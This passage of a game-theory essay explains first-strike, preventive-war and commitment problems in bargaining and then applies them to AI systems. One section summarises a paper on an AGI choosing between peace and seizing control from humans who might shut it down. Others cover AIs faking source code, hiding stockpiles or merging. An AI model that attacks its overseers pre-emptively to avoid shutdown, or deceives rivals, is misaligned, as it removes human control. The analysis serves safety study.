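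In the second case, there are still settlements that both sides prefer to war. The table shows what each side expects to get for each way the war could start, assuming A wins 60% of the time if both attack at once.

| How the war starts | A expects | B expects | A's share in splits both prefer to that war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks first | 600 | 200 | 600 to 800 |
| Both attack at once | 480 | 320 | 480 to 680 |
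| B attacks first | 360 | 440 | 360 to 560 |

The range in each row is 200 units wide. If A gets 580 and B gets 420, for example, both do better than in a war they start together. But either could get more by attacking first (600 for A, 440 for B), so each has a reason to break the agreement. A stable split would have to be in both the top and bottom ranges, which don't overlap.

Fearon calls the set of stable splits the "de facto" bargaining range. Powell warns that readers can easily mistake the absence of stable splits for the absence of the bargaining range itself. Powell also compares the problem to a sudden shift of power, because a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

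The advantage needed to rule out every stable split depends on how destructive the war would be.

| Fraction that war destroys | Largest value of p_f − p_s that leaves a stable split |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

If war would destroy half of everything, an equal split is stable even if whoever attacks first is certain to win. The two disarmed rivals who produced 500 units each were in this position. But if war would destroy very little, no split is stable when striking first improves the odds of winning by even one percentage point.

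If only one side gains from surprise, the stable splits may just move in its favor. In the earlier example, where surprise raised A's chance of winning to 0.9, A needs 720 units. If B gains nothing by attacking first, it still needs only 240, so an agreement giving A 740 units would hold without an enforcer.

In Fearon's own version, with separate costs c_A and c_B, A prefers a share x to attacking if x is greater than p_f − c_A, and B prefers the rest if x is less than p_s + c_B. Stable splits therefore exist when p_f − p_s is less than c_A + c_B. In the $100 example, where war costs each player $20, a stable split exists if striking first raises a player's chance of winning by less than 40 percentage points. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, each player expects $45 from attacking, so both will keep to an even split. At 75%, each expects $55, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

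### Better odds, lower costs or more decisive wars

Fearon distinguishes three things people might mean when they say a weapon favors the offense. Only one of them, better odds for the attacker, creates the gunslingers' problem.

An attacker might instead have the same odds as a defender but lower costs. Suppose the attacker in the $100 example pays $5 and the defender pays $35, and each still has an even chance of winning. Each player expects $45 from attacking, so any split that gives both more than $45 is stable. Cheap attacks narrow the range from $40 to $10, but some range remains as long as attacking costs something.

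Offensive weapons might also make wars more decisive, with total victory or defeat more likely and stalemate rarer. Fearon argues that this can make war less likely, because states that care most about survival will find war more dangerous. The effect depends on how each side values its holdings. Suppose two equally matched sides would lose 200 of their combined 1,000 units in a war. Compare a certain stalemate that leaves each with 400 units to an even chance of holding all 800.

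| How a side values its share | Least it accepts if war ends in stalemate | Least it accepts if war is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 400 | 200 |
| Proportional (risk-neutral) | 400 | 400 |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 400 | 566 |

Decisive weapons widen the bargaining range for risk-averse rivals, leave it unchanged for ordinary resource maximizers, and remove every acceptable split for risk-seeking rivals.

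An advantage for the defender always widens the range of stable splits. If A would win 60% of the time by attacking and 70% of the time if B attacked, A would need at least 480 units to choose not to attack, and B would need at least 240. The range would be 280 units wide, 80 more than the war would destroy.

### A narrower range in 1914

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every stable split. If they did, leaders would reason that one side will want to attack however they settle their disputes. Fearon finds no leaders who thought this way even in July 1914, when European governments apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first. These governments had been at peace with the same military technology until then. During the crisis, they did not worry about a first strike until quite late, and attacking first also had political disadvantages. The German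 chancellor, for instance, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor so that Britain might stay neutral.

Other writers give fear of a first strike a larger role. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote that each power mobilized and attacked mainly because it feared a decisive blow if it waited. They also note the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany had aggressive aims from the start. Iklé's account is compatible with Fearon's if fear hastened the last decisions in a crisis that had other causes. If the advantage of striking first had been large enough to rule out every agreement, it would be harder to explain why there was no war in 1913.

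Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually make war more likely by narrowing the bargaining range, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. For example, when the prize came in four blocks of 250 units and A had a 0.7 chance of winning, A could take three blocks and leave B with one. If attacking first raises each side's chance of winning by five percentage points, A needs at least 600 units to prefer peace and B needs at least 280. B will no longer accept one block, although stable splits would still exist if the blocks were smaller.

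When the bargaining range is narrow, smaller errors and fewer threats can also be enough to cause war. Fearon argues that in 1914 relatively few costly signals of resolve committed both sides to war, and that more might have been needed if leaders had thought defense had the advantage. Relying on surprise can also make errors harder to correct. Before the war of 1904, Russia badly underestimated Japan, but Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

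### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Even if neither side is tempted to attack a peaceful rival, each may attack because it fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other when both sides are rational. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar does, and each further suspicion seems to add a reason to shoot first.

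Schelling's first model does not support this intuition, because suspicion in it either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain. Each player values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being attacked by surprise at −0.5. Each also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both players know these chances. If the chance is 0.2 for each, a player expects 0.64 from trying to keep the peace and 0.4 from attacking. Both therefore hold back, and each player's chance of attacking stays at 0.2. If one player's chance of an irrational attack rises above 0.5, the other does better by attacking, and both attack.

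Schelling found that fear of attack can spiral gradually when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A less sensitive system may classify an attacking plane as a seagull, while a more sensitive one may classify a seagull as a plane and set off a counterattack. A side that becomes more afraid has reason to make its system more sensitive, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same.

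Powell rejects the idea that rational adversaries would convince themselves to go to war. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identifies four general conditions under which a nuclear crisis is completely stable despite an advantage to striking first. Powell's chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (published online in 2009) describes a large class of games in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero. It also considers crises among M nuclear superpowers, where M is greater than two. Such a crisis is completely stable if a first strike makes sense only when the probability of war seems higher than (M − 1)/M, which is two thirds for three powers and four fifths for five.

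Fearon is also skeptical. If each side wants to attack only when it expects the other to, they face a coordination problem, and Fearon thinks two states could easily solve it by talking. But talking may not be enough if neither side knows what the other wants. Baliga and Sjöström show that, under some assumptions, even a small chance of meeting a committed aggressor can make war certain between sides that would prefer peace. They call this the Hobbesian trap.

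The following numbers fit their model. Two equally strong sides hold 500 units each. A side that attacks alone wins everything with probability 0.75, and war costs each side 150 units. An attacker also bears a private cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 240 units. One side in eight has a private cost below 100 and attacks even a peaceful rival. The others would keep the peace if they were sure their rival would too.

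If a side expects an attack with probability q, it does better by attacking whenever its private cost is below 100 + 150q. At first q is 1/8, so sides with costs up to about 119 attack as well. That raises q to about 0.24, so sides with costs up to about 136 also attack, and the process continues until everyone attacks. Unlike the players in Schelling's first model, each side here is uncertain how much fear would make its rival attack.

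Visible restraint can break this chain. Baliga and Sjöström add a stage in which each side decides whether to mobilize, and only a side that has mobilized can attack. With the same numbers, about four fifths of sides don't mobilize, and the chance of peace rises from zero to about 76%. They accept the risk of being unprepared for an aggressor because mobilizing would frighten a rival that wants peace.

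Schelling similarly argues that a side can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying for its rival's warning system. In the example where the two demands added up to 104%, suppose A gave up enough of that ability to lower its chance of winning if it struck first from 0.75 to 0.65. A would then need 520 units and B would still need 440, so any split giving A between 520 and 560 would be stable. A would do better than the 480 it expects if both attack at once, provided B could see that A had not secretly restored the ability.

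### First strikes with or against AI

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AGI and the people who could shut it down. The AGI can stay peaceful or try to seize control, and the humans can trust it or try to disable it first. If neither side gains by attacking a peaceful counterpart, peace and mutual attack are both possible equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If the AGI gains by confronting humans even when they leave it alone, conflict is the only equilibrium. The paper also suggests that an AGI has more reason to confront humans if it expects them to attack soon.

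In a race between states to build AGI, fear of retaliation may not restrain whoever moves first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state with an aligned AGI would dominate its rivals completely, leaving them unable to threaten retaliation. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of launching the strike, π is the probability that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 when π is 0.5 and 9,100 when π is 0.1.

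That assumption is open to dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such an advantage even if the attacker had a superintelligence, and notes that others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But it also warns that unfounded worries about a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Each side uses its own estimate of p_f or p_s to decide whether to attack, so if both overestimate the advantage of surprise, they can fail to find a stable split even when one exists.

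Cyberattacks seem especially likely to reward the side that moves first, since a defender who is warned can often defeat them quickly. An attacker with access to a rival's network may therefore feel pressure to use it before losing it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could reduce this pressure by letting attackers gain access quickly when they need it, leaving them less reason to break in beforehand. Surprise would also matter less if AI made attacks succeed even against an alert defender, though according to the paper, it is far from clear that AI will give attackers so large an advantage. Even with such an advantage, an attacker would still benefit from striking first if the attack disabled the rival's ability to strike back.

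## What if the matter and energy being divided are also the means of fighting?

A settlement can change the odds of a later war even if neither side plans a surprise attack. If A receives 660 units of matter and energy and B receives 340, A can build weapons from its share and then demand some of B's. This problem doesn't arise when two people divide money held by a court, because the larger share brings no power over the court. States face the same problem as A and B when they bargain over territory with military value. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967.

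The odds of winning can also change for reasons unrelated to the division, such as one side's economy growing faster. This simpler case shows why a side that expects to decline might fight.

### Fighting before the odds change

Suppose the disputed resources yield 1,000 units of output every year. A would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war fought this year and a 0.7 chance in any later year. War would permanently reduce output by a fifth, and the winner would get the rest. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 800 = 560 units a year.

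Both sides would do better if B received 600 units every year and A received 400, since A expects only 240 a year from a war now. But from next year, A could expect 560 a year by attacking, so it would no longer accept 400. B can therefore count on at most 440 a year from then on. A can compensate B by giving it more this year, but there are only 1,000 units to give.

With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 560/(1 − 0.9) = 5,600 units to B. The best peace that A can credibly offer is worth 1,000 + 0.9 × 440/(1 − 0.9) = 4,960. B therefore starts a preventive war, even though both sides know all the facts and would have preferred a permanent split of 600 for B and 400 for A. Fearon asked why a rising power doesn't appease a declining one. The reason is that once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep making concessions, and B knows this.

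B would accept the peace if it cared less about the future. Below a discount factor of about 0.79, one year of receiving everything makes up for the worse terms that follow.

*Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 decision to invade Ukraine is consistent with this logic. It also lists China's 1950 intervention in Korea, which aimed to stop the United States from unifying the country and placing forces on the Chinese border. Fear of decline is only part of a bargaining explanation, which also has to show that no credible concession would have been large enough.

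### Powell's inefficiency condition

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let V be the present value of all future output, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be the present values that A and B can each secure by fighting at time t. If A is the rising side and δ is the discount factor, bargaining fails when

δM_A(t + 1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side measures how much A's value from fighting rises from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two rivals save by not fighting. War follows when this shift in power exceeds the surplus.

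In the example, V is 10,000 units, M_A is 2,400 and M_B is 5,600, so the surplus is 2,000. A's value from fighting will be 5,600 next year, which is worth 5,040 today, or 2,640 more than M_A. This increase exceeds the surplus by 640 units, so B expects 640 more from war (5,600) than A can credibly offer (4,960).

The condition becomes simpler for very patient sides. If A's chance of winning rises from p to p + Δ, multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

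δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d

As δ approaches 1, the terms in p cancel and leave

Δ(1 − d) > d

This condition has the same form as the one under which a first-strike advantage rules out every stable split, so the thresholds are the same. A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the resources, but only by just over 5 if it destroys a twentieth.

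Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars. In both, the sides divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions, and one side can use force to secure a larger share before its position weakens.

The condition compares one period with the next, but Krainin (2017) finds in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that a slow but persistent shift can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

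Extending Powell's reasoning shows why. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over twenty years, by 2 points a year, and the discount factor is 0.99. All future output is now worth 100,000 units, and B can secure 56,000 by fighting today. In twenty years A will be able to secure 56,000 by fighting, which is worth about 45,800 today. The two claims total about 101,800 units, more than there is to divide, even if A takes nothing for the first twenty years. The sides therefore cannot stay at peace throughout, even though no yearly shift comes close to 25 points.

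### When concessions change the odds

In these examples A grows stronger whatever B does. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies the case in which A grows stronger because B gives it something. Each year A demands a division, and B accepts it or fights. The odds of winning depend on what each side held the year before. B can therefore fight at the old odds when it hears a demand, but if B accepts, A has a year to turn the new resources into military strength.

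Fearon finds that A can always make a demand small enough that B would rather grant it than suffer the losses of a war, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. This holds as long as the resources are divisible, neither side is risk-seeking, and small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly.

Suppose each side receives 500 units a year, A's chance of winning equals its share, and B would lose 500 units once by going to war. With a discount factor of 0.9, the combined income of both sides is worth 10,000 units, so B expects 0.5 × 10,000 − 500 = 4,500 units from fighting. If A demands 5 more units a year, B gets 495 this year and could expect 4,450 from fighting next year, which is worth 4,005 today. The total is again 4,500, so B gives in. The same calculation applies every year, and after a century B has nothing left. Schelling called this "salami tactics".

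B resists harder when the disputed resources have military use. If they had none, A could demand 50 units at once and then nothing more. Because they affect the odds of winning, A needs ten years to gain the same 50 units. More patience slows the process further. At a discount factor of 0.99, A can take only 0.05 units a year.

Whether B loses everything depends on how strongly resources affect the odds. The table keeps the same costs and a discount factor of 0.9, and assumes even odds when holdings are equal.

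| Rise in A's chance of winning when its share rises by one percentage point, near an even split | A's eventual yearly holdings |
|---|---|
| Half a point | About 600, from almost any starting division |
| One point | 1,000 |
| Two points | 1,000 if A starts above 450, about 50 if it starts below |

In the first row, B's odds of winning fall slowly as it gives up resources, and it eventually has so little compared with its strength that it would rather fight than concede more. Fearon calls this "defense dominance". In the last row, each concession weakens B so much that the next one is even harder to refuse. Fearon shows that this contrast depends little on who makes the offers.

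### Concessions that cause a sudden jump

Peace can fail if a small concession abruptly changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon imagines two states with a river halfway between their capitals. A state that controls its own bank can defend itself, but if it loses any of that bank, the other state can conquer it.

Suppose each state receives 500 units a year and A, which is slightly better at fighting, has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that costs each side a one-time 500 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, war is worth 0.6 × 10,000 − 500 = 5,500 to A. Its present share is worth only 5,000, so A will fight unless B concedes something. Both would prefer a permanent division of 600 and 400 to war, since it is worth 6,000 to A and 4,000 to B. But once A crosses the river, it can demand everything, so B can expect less than 500 units in total if it concedes, compared with 3,500 if it fights.

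If resources change hands only in large blocks, each concession shifts the balance of power sharply. Fearon finds that very patient sides then fight whenever one of them would rather go to war than keep its present share. If both sides are equally good at turning resources into strength, this happens when their power is moderately unequal. Roughly equal sides have no reason to fight, and a very weak side has too little chance of winning to demand more.

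In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause war if the sides are patient enough. Powell points out that this result depends partly on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with an endless future. Suppose war instead destroys a fraction d of output forever. If the dissatisfied side makes the offers, it keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so its rival has no surplus to offset the jump, and any jump can still cause war. If the other side makes the offers, the jump must exceed d/(1 − d) to cause war, which is again 25 points if war destroys a fifth of output.

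### Paying enough before the shift

In the first example, A could not prevent the war because its payment this year was 640 units too small. If A had 640 units in reserve, it could give B 1,640 this year and 440 in every later year, which B values as much as war. A would then have 4,400 units in present value, compared with 2,400 from fighting. A slightly larger payment would leave both sides better off than war would.

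*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) shows that war never occurs when everyone knows the facts and the sides can make transfers of any size in goods that do not themselves change the odds of winning. This is true even though a side that accepts a transfer today can demand another tomorrow. Both sides take the later demands into account, and avoiding war always saves enough to cover a transfer that each prefers to war. The sides don't need a treaty because each transfer only has to keep the peace until the next one.

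War becomes possible again when the side that has to pay cannot pay enough. Its current output may be too small, and lenders may refuse to lend to it because they expect it to default. Some assets are also hard to hand over without a war. Baliga and Sjöström mention the skills of a country's engineers and land that custom forbids a government to give away.

Matter and energy should be easier to transfer than skills. A side whose strength comes from what it holds can compensate its rival by handing over resources that would have increased that strength. If A gave B some of its power plants, the transfer would both compensate B and slow A's rise. But A would have to give up its advantage before using it, and it would have a reason to do so only if it believed that B would otherwise attack.

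### How fighting can make peace possible

If a commitment problem causes a war, the sides can't settle until peace becomes credible. War can make it credible by eliminating one side, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, report that 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory. They argue that fighting can also remove the commitment problem by destroying what an attacker hopes to win.

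In the model, two sides can negotiate before every battle, but either can attack after agreeing to a deal. In the worked example, each side starts with 30 units and they dispute a prize of 12, for a total of 72. Each side loses one unit per battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of ending the war with one side's collapse. If only one side attacks, only the other can collapse in that battle. The survivor takes everything left.

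An even split at the start would give each side 36 units, but a surprise attack would be worth about 37.3, so neither side could trust the other to keep the deal. They fight instead. If neither side has collapsed after twelve battles, they divide the remaining 48 units, because a surprise attack is then worth slightly less than keeping the deal.

| Total remaining | Each side's half | Value of a surprise attack |
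|---|---|---|
| 72 | 36 | 37.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 28.3 |
| 48 | 24 | 23.97 |

An attack is worth much less at 48 units than at 50 because failure would mean a longer war. At 50, the sides would settle after just one more battle, so an attacker risks little. A failed attack at 48 would lead to six more battles before the next chance of peace, when only 34 units would remain.

The prospect of an early peace therefore keeps the war going. After the first five rounds, the sides could settle immediately if each could credibly threaten to respond to an attack by fighting until one side was exhausted. But neither would carry out this threat, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity.

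If the sides reach the settlement and divide the 48 units evenly, each gets 24, less than the 30 it could have kept by conceding the whole prize at the start. Fighting is still rational at the start, because each side can expect about 31 units from it on average, mostly from the chance that its rival collapses early. The probability that both survive all twelve battles is 0.82^12, or about 9%, so in this example war usually solves the commitment problem by eliminating one side. Richer rivals fight for longer, since the total has to shrink further before peace becomes credible. If each side started with 35 units, they would fight 17 battles before settling.

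### Dividing matter and energy

These models are about states, and most concern territory. Applying them to AI systems that divide matter and energy is an inference. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Compounding growth could produce large shifts in power from small initial differences. Suppose A and B each hold 10 units and can expand into 980 unclaimed units. A's holdings double every year, while B's grow by half. After about six and a half years they have claimed everything, and A holds about 860 of the 1,000 units. If B instead fights at the start, when the two are equally matched, it has a 0.5 chance of eventually claiming the entire stock.

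An early war of this kind would also destroy very little of the eventual prize. If it used up a fifth of the 20 units the sides hold, the winner would start expanding with 16 units and would still reach the rest, but later. As a share of all 1,000 units, d would be below half a percent, so even a small expected shift could rule out a peaceful division. A could promise B half of the final stock, but would have little reason to keep that promise once it held most of the units. A could more credibly offer to share whatever makes it grow faster, because B would then grow at the same rate and would not have to rely on A's restraint.

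Growth also makes the future matter more. If total output grows by 4% a year, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values next year's output at 0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988 of this year's. It therefore bargains as a much more patient agent would if output were constant, and patience makes preventive war more likely.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing to build superintelligence. It claims that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. Under Powell's condition, when two very patient states expect one's chance of winning a war to rise from 50% to 100%, the other prefers to attack first if war would destroy less than a third of what they are dividing. A nuclear war might well destroy more than that, but a limited strike on data centers might destroy much less, if it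 did not escalate.

Energy differs from most other assets because nobody can return it once it has been used. Suppose A and B each hold 500 units of fuel and agree to burn at most 50 a year. A burns 300 in the first year to build weapons. Even if B discovers this and A surrenders its last 200 units, A keeps the weapons, so B needs to detect a violation before A has burned much. But fuel that A uses to make paperclips can no longer power an attack. If both sides used up their shares at the same pace to make things they wanted, they would have less and less to fight with. A side that did this while its rival was still saving fuel would be in the most danger.

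Hidden stockpiles create another kind of jump. Suppose A and B each declare 500 units, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the units, including any that A has hidden. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, A would need 1,000 hidden units to reach Powell's threshold, which in this case is a 25-point rise in its chance of winning. It would need about 118 if war would destroy a twentieth, and about 21 if war would destroy a hundredth. Inspections therefore have to be more thorough when war would be less destructive.

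Distance slows inspection and punishment. Fearon notes that a period in his model includes the time a side needs to turn new resources into military strength. Long delays similarly let a shift in power grow before a rival can respond. Suppose B is ten light-years from A and its forces travel at half the speed of light. News of a violation takes ten years to reach B, and its forces need another twenty to arrive. If A's chance of winning rises by one percentage point a year, it gains 30 points in that time, which is more than the 25-point threshold for a war that destroys a fifth of the resources.

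But distance also makes conquest harder. An attacker would have to spend energy on the journey, and a defender that saw the attack coming could spend the same amount on preparing. If even a large advantage in resources then did little to improve an attacker's odds, distant rivals would be in what Fearon calls defense dominance, where neither side can take much from the other through gradual demands. Distance between two AI systems could therefore make a division harder to verify but easier to defend, and which effect is larger would depend on how many resources an attack across that distance would use.

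## Could advanced AI systems make a division binding?

In most of the exceptions so far, both sides would like an agreement, but one of them would later break it. The table covers the earlier case in which the option of striking first ruled out every stable split, with an assumed agreement of 580 units for A and 420 for B.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A 580, B 420 | A 360, B 440 |
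| A attacks | A 600, B 200 | A 480, B 320 |

A and B each get more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both attack than if they both keep the peace. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two companies in this position could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but no court has power over two AI systems strong enough to fight over a planet.

Advanced AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people and governments can't. A program can copy itself, show another program how it works, and build a successor with a different goal.

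### Would sufficiently rational agents ever fight?

In June 2017, LessWrong users argued about this under the post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. The post compares an AI that builds its own successor with an AI that deals with a rival. In both cases, the AI has to rely on an agent too complex for it to understand fully.

One commenter argued that an AI knows the goal of a successor it builds, but a rival can send it fake source code, and the more advanced the two AIs are, the harder it is for either to prove its values. The commenter concluded that each would always suspect the other of cheating and would be safer destroying it.

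Another participant replied that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on its likely outcome and divide the resources accordingly. The participant added that superintelligences would find a way to secure such a deal, even if people today might not see how. A third person pointed out that this doesn't address Fearon's two explanations of war, and that superintelligences might not be able to make commitments.

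The optimist answered that sufficiently rational agents should be able to commit themselves in advance. This makes the claim true almost by definition, but leaves open whether any real AI would be rational in that sense. The skeptic replied that an AI able to prove its good faith might also be able to fake the proof. That objection is hard to dismiss, so the optimist's case depends on whether some procedure works even when neither side trusts the other.

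### A successor with both goals

The optimist proposed that the two AIs merge. They would bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it at a site they both monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and shut themselves down. The joint AI would then pursue both goals. Clifton describes a similar "value handshake", in which the AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

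The optimist said the AIs could design the process so that any deviation would help the other side. Suppose A and B each hold 500 units, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the units. The successor defends whichever side keeps the agreement. If B hands the successor 5 units and A then attacks, A's 500 units face B's 495 and the successor's 5, so A has a 0.5 chance of winning, the same as before the merger began. If A has already handed over some units, its chance is lower. The skeptic worried that one AI might stay on when both were supposed to shut down, but by then it would have nothing left to fight with unless it had hidden some units.

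Another commenter objected that two utility functions, the scales on which agents rank outcomes, cannot be combined. The optimist suggested a weighted sum, with the weights set by bargaining. For two ordinary resource maximizers, a weighted sum won't reliably produce the agreed split. If the successor maximizes 0.66 times A's units plus 0.34 times B's, every unit counts for more when it goes to A, so A gets all 1,000. With equal weights, the successor is indifferent between all divisions. It could produce a split of 660 and 340 by maximizing 0.66 × ln(A's units) + 0.34 × ln(B's units), where ln is the natural logarithm, or by following a rule that fixes the shares.

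A weighted sum works better when some resources suit one goal more than the other. Suppose 500 units are steel, which can make two paperclips or one thumbtack per unit, and 500 are brass, which can make one paperclip or two thumbtacks per unit. If A and B each took half of each metal, they would make 750 paperclips and 750 thumbtacks. A successor that gave both products equal weight would make 1,000 of each. A and B could also get this result by trading metals.

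The weight a merged AI gave to each side's values would reflect what that side could do in a war. In the 2017 exchange, the optimist said that if a paperclip maximizer had a button that could destroy half of what its rival valued, the merged AI would put more weight on paperclips. The skeptic feared that this would encourage AIs to build such buttons before negotiating. The optimist thought the AIs would account for the predicted result of an arms race without having one.

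### How much trust a deal needs

Clifton suggests that an AGI could let its rivals inspect a copy of it until they understood the commitments it had made. This only works if the copy matches the AI that controls the weapons and that AI stays the same afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists both problems among the difficulties with this kind of commitment: one side may be unable to inspect all of the other's code, or the other may change it after the inspection.

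Building a successor in front of both sides avoids part of the problem, because neither has to trust the other's account of what its existing code does. One commenter noted that an AI creating a new agent inside its own test environment can see the agent's workings accurately and in detail. But two rivals building an agent together also have to watch each other, and one may know a way to sabotage the agent that the other would miss.

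A side may still prefer a deal that carries some risk of sabotage. In the running example, suppose the merger gives A 660 units and B 340. If A believes sabotage would leave it with nothing, it still prefers merging to the 560 units it expects from war as long as the chance of sabotage is below 1 − 560/660, or about 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other wars, with the two sides always splitting the savings from peace equally.

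| Fraction that war destroys | Highest chance of betrayal A would accept | Highest chance of betrayal B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 15.2% | 29.4% |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 1.7% |

If war would destroy only 1% of the resources, A would have to be more than 99% sure that the deal was sound. The weaker side can accept more risk because it expects less from fighting.

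### Commitments that depend on each other

An unconditional promise to keep the peace doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If A makes one, B gets 440 units by attacking and only 420 by keeping the peace. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a conditional commitment can solve the problem but is typically much harder to construct, probably because an agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behavior.

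In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how such commitments could work between programs that read each other's code. Suppose A and B each let a program decide for them, and each program keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Two such programs keep the peace, which gives A 580 units and B 420. If A submits any other program, B's program attacks and A gets at most 480. B also loses by switching, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

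That test is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will fight if they differ by one character. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a more robust program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two of these programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each waits for proof about the other. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

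Kalai and colleagues extended Tennenholtz's idea in 2010. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) explains that they allow general conditional commitment devices, not just computer programs, which avoids problems of circularity. Their theorem covers any outcome that gives each side more than it can guarantee itself. In the example, A can guarantee itself 480 units by attacking, and B can guarantee itself 320. Conditional commitments could therefore sustain any split that gives A between 480 and 680 units, although no split was stable without them. The theorem doesn't determine which split the two sides would choose.

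These results mostly assume that each side can read the other's commitment perfectly. Suppose instead that an inspection catches a program that plans to attack with probability r, and otherwise mistakes it for a peaceful one. If A cheats, it gets 480 units when B catches it and 600 when B doesn't, so honesty pays when

480r + 600(1 − r) ≤ 580

This holds for both A and B when r is at least 1/6. Such poor inspections are enough only because a surprise attack gains so little here. If a surprise attack were certain to succeed, each side could expect 800 units from one, and inspections would have to catch A's cheating at least 69% of the time and B's at least 79%.

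Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might face. If this information never depends on the actual opponent, the game is equivalent to the original one. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that could persist in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs spread.

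*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that agents would have to disclose their strategies or source code to reveal their commitments, which may be impractical, and that these commitments may work in incompatible ways. An AI that discloses its code may also reveal its military plans.

### Handing the weapons to an enforcer

The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, proposes that rivals give control of their weapons to an AI they all trust. Governments already enforce contracts between citizens, and the American states gave control of military force to a federal government. Rival great powers have never had an institution they trusted enough to give it that kind of power. The essay suggests that they might trust an AI because it could come with strong guarantees that it would keep following particular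 rules.

An enforcer can make a division binding without being unbeatable. In the table at the start, A wins 75% of the time if it attacks a peaceful B, and B wins 55% of the time if it attacks a peaceful A. If an enforcer lowered both chances by three percentage points, A could expect 576 units from attacking and B could expect 416, so both would prefer to keep 580 and 420. If surprise gave a larger advantage, the enforcer would have to be stronger. But an enforcer strong enough to defeat both sides could also take everything, so by accepting it, A and B would run the same risk as they would from sabotage in a merger.

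Unlike a joint successor, an enforcer leaves A and B with their own resources and goals. If those resources can become weapons, the enforcer also has to monitor how A and B use them.

*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting an AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, doesn't by itself show how the AI will behave, but argues that superhuman AIs could get enough assurance by inspecting each other, training a successor together or holding its weights in joint custody. Political leaders might accept the arrangement because they would already rely on AIs to run their armed forces and would only need to trust it more than the alternative. The essay predicts that small agreements will lead to larger ones until nobody holds weapons that could challenge the settlement.

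One commenter agreed that deals could weaken the competitive pressures that many bleak forecasts depend on. An objector argued that as the stakes rose, the possibility of losing would become intolerable and the situation would end "in fire". The objector also wanted the essay to show that AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of someone taking everything.

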